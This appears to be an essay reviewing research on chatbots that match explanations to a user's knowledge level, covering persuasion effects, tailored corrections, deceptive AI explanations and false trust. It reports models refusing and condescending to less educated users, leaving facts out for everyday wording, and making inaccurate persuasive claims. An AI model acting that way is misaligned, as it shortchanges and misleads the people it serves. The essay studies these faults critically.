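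The simplest kind of personalisation closely resembles the financial method, which also gave the chatbot the user's rating and reasons. This personalisation had a small effect, which suggests that a chatbot needs little advance knowledge of someone's reasons. But participants could also state their reasons during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average, so the models without personal information had a chance to answer them too. The experiment shows little benefit from knowing who someone is and what she thinks. It doesn't test the benefit of knowing how much she understands, because none of the methods set out to change how difficult the explanations were.

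### An ordinary message or a wrong one

Tailoring has somewhat larger effects in research on human persuasion. *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan, 2022) combined 702 experiments, involving 206,482 people, on motivational matching, which fits a message to what its audience wants, needs or values. On average, receiving a matched message had a correlation of 0.20 with being persuaded. Other ways of matching messages to people usually average less than 0.10.

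The financial result can be put on the same scale. If $d$ is the difference between two equally large groups, divided by the standard deviation within them, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + 4}}$$

The published standard errors imply that belief shifts in the matched and below-level arms had a standard deviation of about 51 points. The 28.7-point gap therefore corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.56 and an $r$ of about 0.27 (95% interval roughly 0.14 to 0.39). The average correlation for motivational matching falls inside that interval and would correspond to a gap of about 21 points. A correlation of 0.10, which would correspond to a gap of about 10 points, falls just outside it.

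The meta-analysis also found larger effects when the comparison message conflicted with people's motivations, roughly as the below-level explanations did for investors who wanted a serious answer. But matching worked better when it concerned people's situation rather than their lasting traits, and when researchers created the characteristic instead of measuring it. Ross and colleagues measured a fairly stable trait, so based on those two findings, their effect should have been smaller than average.

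There is much less evidence on tailoring by language models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only seven experiments that compared models directly with human persuaders and met its criteria, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models and the humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval -0.05 to 0.09). Results varied widely between experiments, and only one used personalisation, so the meta-analysis can't estimate what tailoring adds. It recommends testing tailoring in several areas, including financial advice.

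*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* compared generic donation appeals with appeals tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religion, and with appeals tailored to the opposite kind of person. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, liberal woman. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read six short appeals for cancer charities and decided how to divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. People wrote half of the appeals and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

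In the first experiment, wrongly tailored appeals raised less money than generic ones, and correctly tailored appeals raised no more. In the second, correctly tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, while generic and wrongly tailored ones received 11.1% and 11.0%. In both experiments, however, readers found GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored appeals less persuasive than its generic ones, and its correctly tailored appeals no more persuasive. Wrong tailoring made no reliable difference to the ratings of appeals written by people, perhaps because people relied on the profiles less heavily than GPT-4.5 did. If so, the "heavy-handed" and "jarring" styles in the financial study may have made its mismatches unusually harmful.

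### Tailored corrections of false news

In *MisinfoEval*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) found a benefit from tailoring in a task closer to correcting misconceptions. Participants scrolled through an imitation social media feed of true and false headlines and could open a short GPT-4 explanation of why a headline was true or false. GPT-4 tailored some explanations to a particular kind of reader, defined by education, gender, race, age and politics. An explanation counted as aligned with a participant if at least two of these five characteristics matched.

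On average, people rated aligned explanations 2.90 for helpfulness, compared with 2.71 for untailored explanations and 2.61 for misaligned ones. In a further test with 157 people, those who saw aligned explanations judged 86% of headlines correctly, compared with 77% in the comparison group (p = 0.008).

However, it is unclear what explanations the comparison group saw. The paper's results describe the group as "non-personalized", but its introduction says they saw misaligned explanations. If they did, the 9 points could again reflect harm from mismatching. An earlier phase of the same project makes this more plausible, because people who read untailored GPT-4 explanations in that phase judged 94% of headlines correctly. The participants and headlines were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no sign that ordinary explanations were holding people back.

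### Why level may matter more than age or politics

Tailoring helps only if people respond differently to the same message. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from personalisation as a sign that people mostly respond alike. This is plausible on political issues, where a figure for the cost of a policy can persuade a young woman and an old man for the same reason.

The level of an explanation is more likely to make a large difference than its fit with the user's age or values. Someone who has never heard of an expense ratio can't use an argument that depends on it, and a professional investor learns nothing from a warning to be careful of fees. But one well-written answer that defines its terms and gives the details could serve both of them. So even if people respond very differently to the simplest and most advanced explanations, they may not need seven levels in between.

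Level also affects how many facts fit in a short reply, but that alone probably can't explain the gap in the financial study, where the below-level correction was 53% smaller than the matched one. In the political conversations, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point larger effect, about 3% of the average effect of 9.4 points. At that rate, a 53% drop from 9.4 points would require about 17 fewer claims, but the average political conversation contained only 5.6. Missing content could explain the gap only if the missing claims mattered far more than typical ones, which is possible when a chatbot has to explain share prices without mentioning shares.

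### Persuasive explanations of false claims

The changes that made the political chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. A model with web access, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

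The errors seem to have been a side effect rather than the source of the persuasion. Telling one model to use made-up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. However, the false claims didn't make the models noticeably less persuasive either, which is a problem for users. A financial chatbot that gives sophisticated users more technical detail would also have more chances to be wrong, often about things its users can't easily check.

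Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested explanations of falsehoods with 589 people and 11,780 ratings of news headlines. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI that was sometimes wrong, and could then revise their rating. One group saw only the word "true" or "false", and the other also saw a reason written by OpenAI's GPT-3.

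*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports the size of the effects. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a reason for the wrong label made the AI's mistakes more harmful, raising belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by another 0.72.

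The finding in the titles, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, is less certain. The researchers did not preregister that comparison, and they measured persuasion by how far ratings moved in either direction. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up only 1 point when an honest AI agrees with her, but down 3 points when a deceptive one contradicts her. If people's first ratings were even slightly better than guesses, deceptive explanations had room to shift them further than honest ones did.

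Among people who saw deceptive explanations of false headlines, those who rated their own knowledge of the topic higher believed the headlines slightly more, by 0.18 points per standard deviation of self-rated knowledge (p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be the reason, but they did not test people's actual knowledge. People could detect some bad arguments, since belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason did not logically support the label. A chatbot that matches its language to the user removes one warning sign, because its mistakes no longer sound out of place, but the user can still check its logic.

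### Can users tell when the AI is wrong?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw an argument for it, arguments for and against it, the model's step-by-step working, or a summary of that working.

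Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Seeing an argument for the answer raised acceptance to 74% for right answers and 58% for wrong ones. Seeing arguments for and against it raised acceptance of right answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%.

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Arguing for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 4, and with 25 people in each group, the smaller increase could easily be due to chance. Showing the model's step-by-step working did not change acceptance of wrong answers. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw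 no explanation, at 47%.

The results also depended on how familiar people were with each problem. In the table, the first figure is the share of the AI's answers that people judged correctly, and the figure in brackets is false trust.

| User's familiarity with the problem | Answer only | Argument for the answer | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 80% (29%) | 77% (33%) | 62% (29%) |
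| Might solve it with more time | 47% (51%) | 61% (37%) | 64% (36%) |
| Cannot solve it | 47% (54%) | 51% (54%) | 57% (46%) |

An argument for the AI's answer barely helped people who couldn't solve a problem, and more than half of the answers they accepted were still wrong. Seeing arguments for and against the answer helped them somewhat more. People who thought they knew the answer did best when they saw no arguments, but that result is very uncertain, since the 62% figure could come from as few as 13 judgments.

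A chatbot that corrects misconceptions normally argues for one side, and the beginners who most need its help may be least able to notice when it is wrong. It could also tell them what supports their view. For the misconception about well-run companies, it would agree that good managers raise profits, then explain why the share price already reflects this. Such a reply is also more accurate than a flat contradiction.

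### When a simpler answer leaves things out

Adapting to a user who seems to know little can also make the answers worse. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found a severe form of this in older models. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. On 817 questions designed around common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the description suggested little education or poor English, so they were more likely to repeat false beliefs to users who may have been least able to recognise them.

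Claude also refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no description of the user. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending 44% of the time, and some imitated broken English. In one reply, it wrote that a question's terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Real users rarely introduce themselves this way, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their invented descriptions were caricatures. The three models are also long out of date. The study is still useful as an early warning about memory features, which let a chatbot carry personal details between conversations.

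Newer models show a milder problem. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 on 60 low-risk medical questions, each written in several ways in English and Chinese, with or without medical vocabulary. One version asked about the age restrictions and "mechanism of immune protection" of a vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, while another asked what ages can get the HPV shot and how it helps protect the body.

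The models answered nearly every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers. But all five models gave less complete answers to questions in everyday words. On a scale from 1 (fully informative) to 5 (no useful information), removing the medical vocabulary made answers 0.117 points worse on average. These answers left out more of the essential facts and gave fewer concrete next steps. Casual phrasing alone barely changed how informative the answers were, so the models seem to have responded to signs of limited knowledge rather than to informality.

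One of the questions concerns folic acid, which helps prevent certain birth defects. A complete answer includes the standard dose of 0.4 mg a day, the advice to start at least three months before conception, and the fact that women at high risk need a higher dose. An answer with only the advice to take folic acid before and during pregnancy is true and easy to read, but a woman can't act on it properly or tell that anything is missing.

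The average effect is small. The best and worst models differed by 0.79 points, nearly seven times the average effect, so choosing a better model would help a user more than learning medical vocabulary. Part of the effect may be reasonable. Someone who asks how a vaccine "helps protect the body" has arguably asked for less detail than someone who asks about its mechanism, but Xu and colleagues scored both answers against the same checklist. They did not measure what users understood or decided, and they caution that the missing information isn't direct evidence of harm.

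To remedy this, they also tried a prompt that told the models to adapt their language to the user but keep the medical content the same. Answers became more informative for four of the five models, including by 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, and slightly less informative for DeepSeek. These are averages over all the questions, so by themselves they don't show that the gap between technical and everyday wording narrowed. Still, the prompt addresses the main weakness of the below-level financial chatbot, whose instructions restricted its vocabulary without ensuring that it kept the facts.

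*MisinfoEval* shows how easily tailoring can remove facts from an explanation. One false headline claimed that special forces had arrested Anthony Fauci, then a senior American health official. GPT-4's untailored explanation said that national media would have reported any serious legal action against him. The version for an "uneducated" young conservative man left out this reason. It called him "mate", said there was no evidence for the claim, and told him not to believe everything on the internet.

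Across many headlines, describing the reader as educated made the text harder and more formal, as one would expect. Describing the reader as Black instead of white made it less formal, although race doesn't indicate how formal an explanation someone wants. Gabriel and colleagues warn that such differences may reflect discriminatory assumptions in the model. A chatbot that guesses a user's level from personal details can rely on a stereotype and give a worse explanation as a result.

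### Help with understanding or hidden influence

Good teachers and doctors routinely adjust their explanations, and few people would call this manipulation. On this view, matching the user's level respects her judgment by helping her use it. An investor can't judge an argument she doesn't understand, but if it is explained in familiar terms, she can check it against what she knows, ask sensible questions and reject it if it is weak. Not adapting isn't neutral either, because a chatbot's default level will suit some users better than others.

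The objection to matching is that it can serve persuasion without improving understanding. Ross and colleagues measured how far beliefs moved, not how much people understood, and a company could use the same method to sell expensive funds. Unlike a teacher's students, who hear one another's lessons, a chatbot's user sees only her own version. She doesn't know how the chatbot has classed her, what it left out, or whether it chose technical words to inform her or to impress her. The last is a serious possibility, because people changed their minds at least as much when the chatbot wrote above their level, in language that many of them probably couldn't follow.

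Both views can be right about different uses of matching. Matching is easiest to defend when the claim is well supported, everyone gets the same facts, and the wording makes the reasons easier to examine. It is hardest to defend when the chatbot chooses facts or a tone because they will change that user's mind. People who understand a topic better should also be less willing to accept bad arguments, while people who were only influenced would accept good and bad arguments alike. The financial experiment can't show which of these happened, because its chatbots argued only for positions that finance professors supported.

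Disclosure would deal with part of the concern. A chatbot could say that it is using the language of the financial news and offer a simpler or more technical version. A company could also tell users whether the chatbot aims to change their minds. Hölbling and colleagues describe a theory that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it or reinterpret the message. If so, being honest about that aim would make misconceptions harder to correct.

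Telling users that a chatbot is matching its explanations to their reading level may weaken the correction only slightly. In the conspiracy experiments, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken it. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a warning that chatbots may present information selectively roughly halved the change in political attitudes, but that warning raised doubts about the information as well as the chatbot's aim. A notice about reading level would probably be more like the first message, although neither set of experiments tested one.

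Letting users choose the level goes further, because it replaces the chatbot's guess with a choice they can see and change. It would help someone who asks in everyday words but wants the exact dose, and the chatbot would have no reason to infer anything from race or education. Most people who tried the complexity slider liked having the choice. Users may still choose badly, especially if they overrate their knowledge, but an investor who finds an answer too technical can switch to a simpler level, which participants in the financial study could not do.

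Letting users choose the level of an explanation protects them only if every level contains the essential facts. Someone who picks the simplest explanation wants easier words, and may not realise that it also leaves out the size of a fee or when the advice is wrong. Designers could first decide which facts an answer must include, as with the medical checklists, and let the user's choice affect only how the chatbot explains them.
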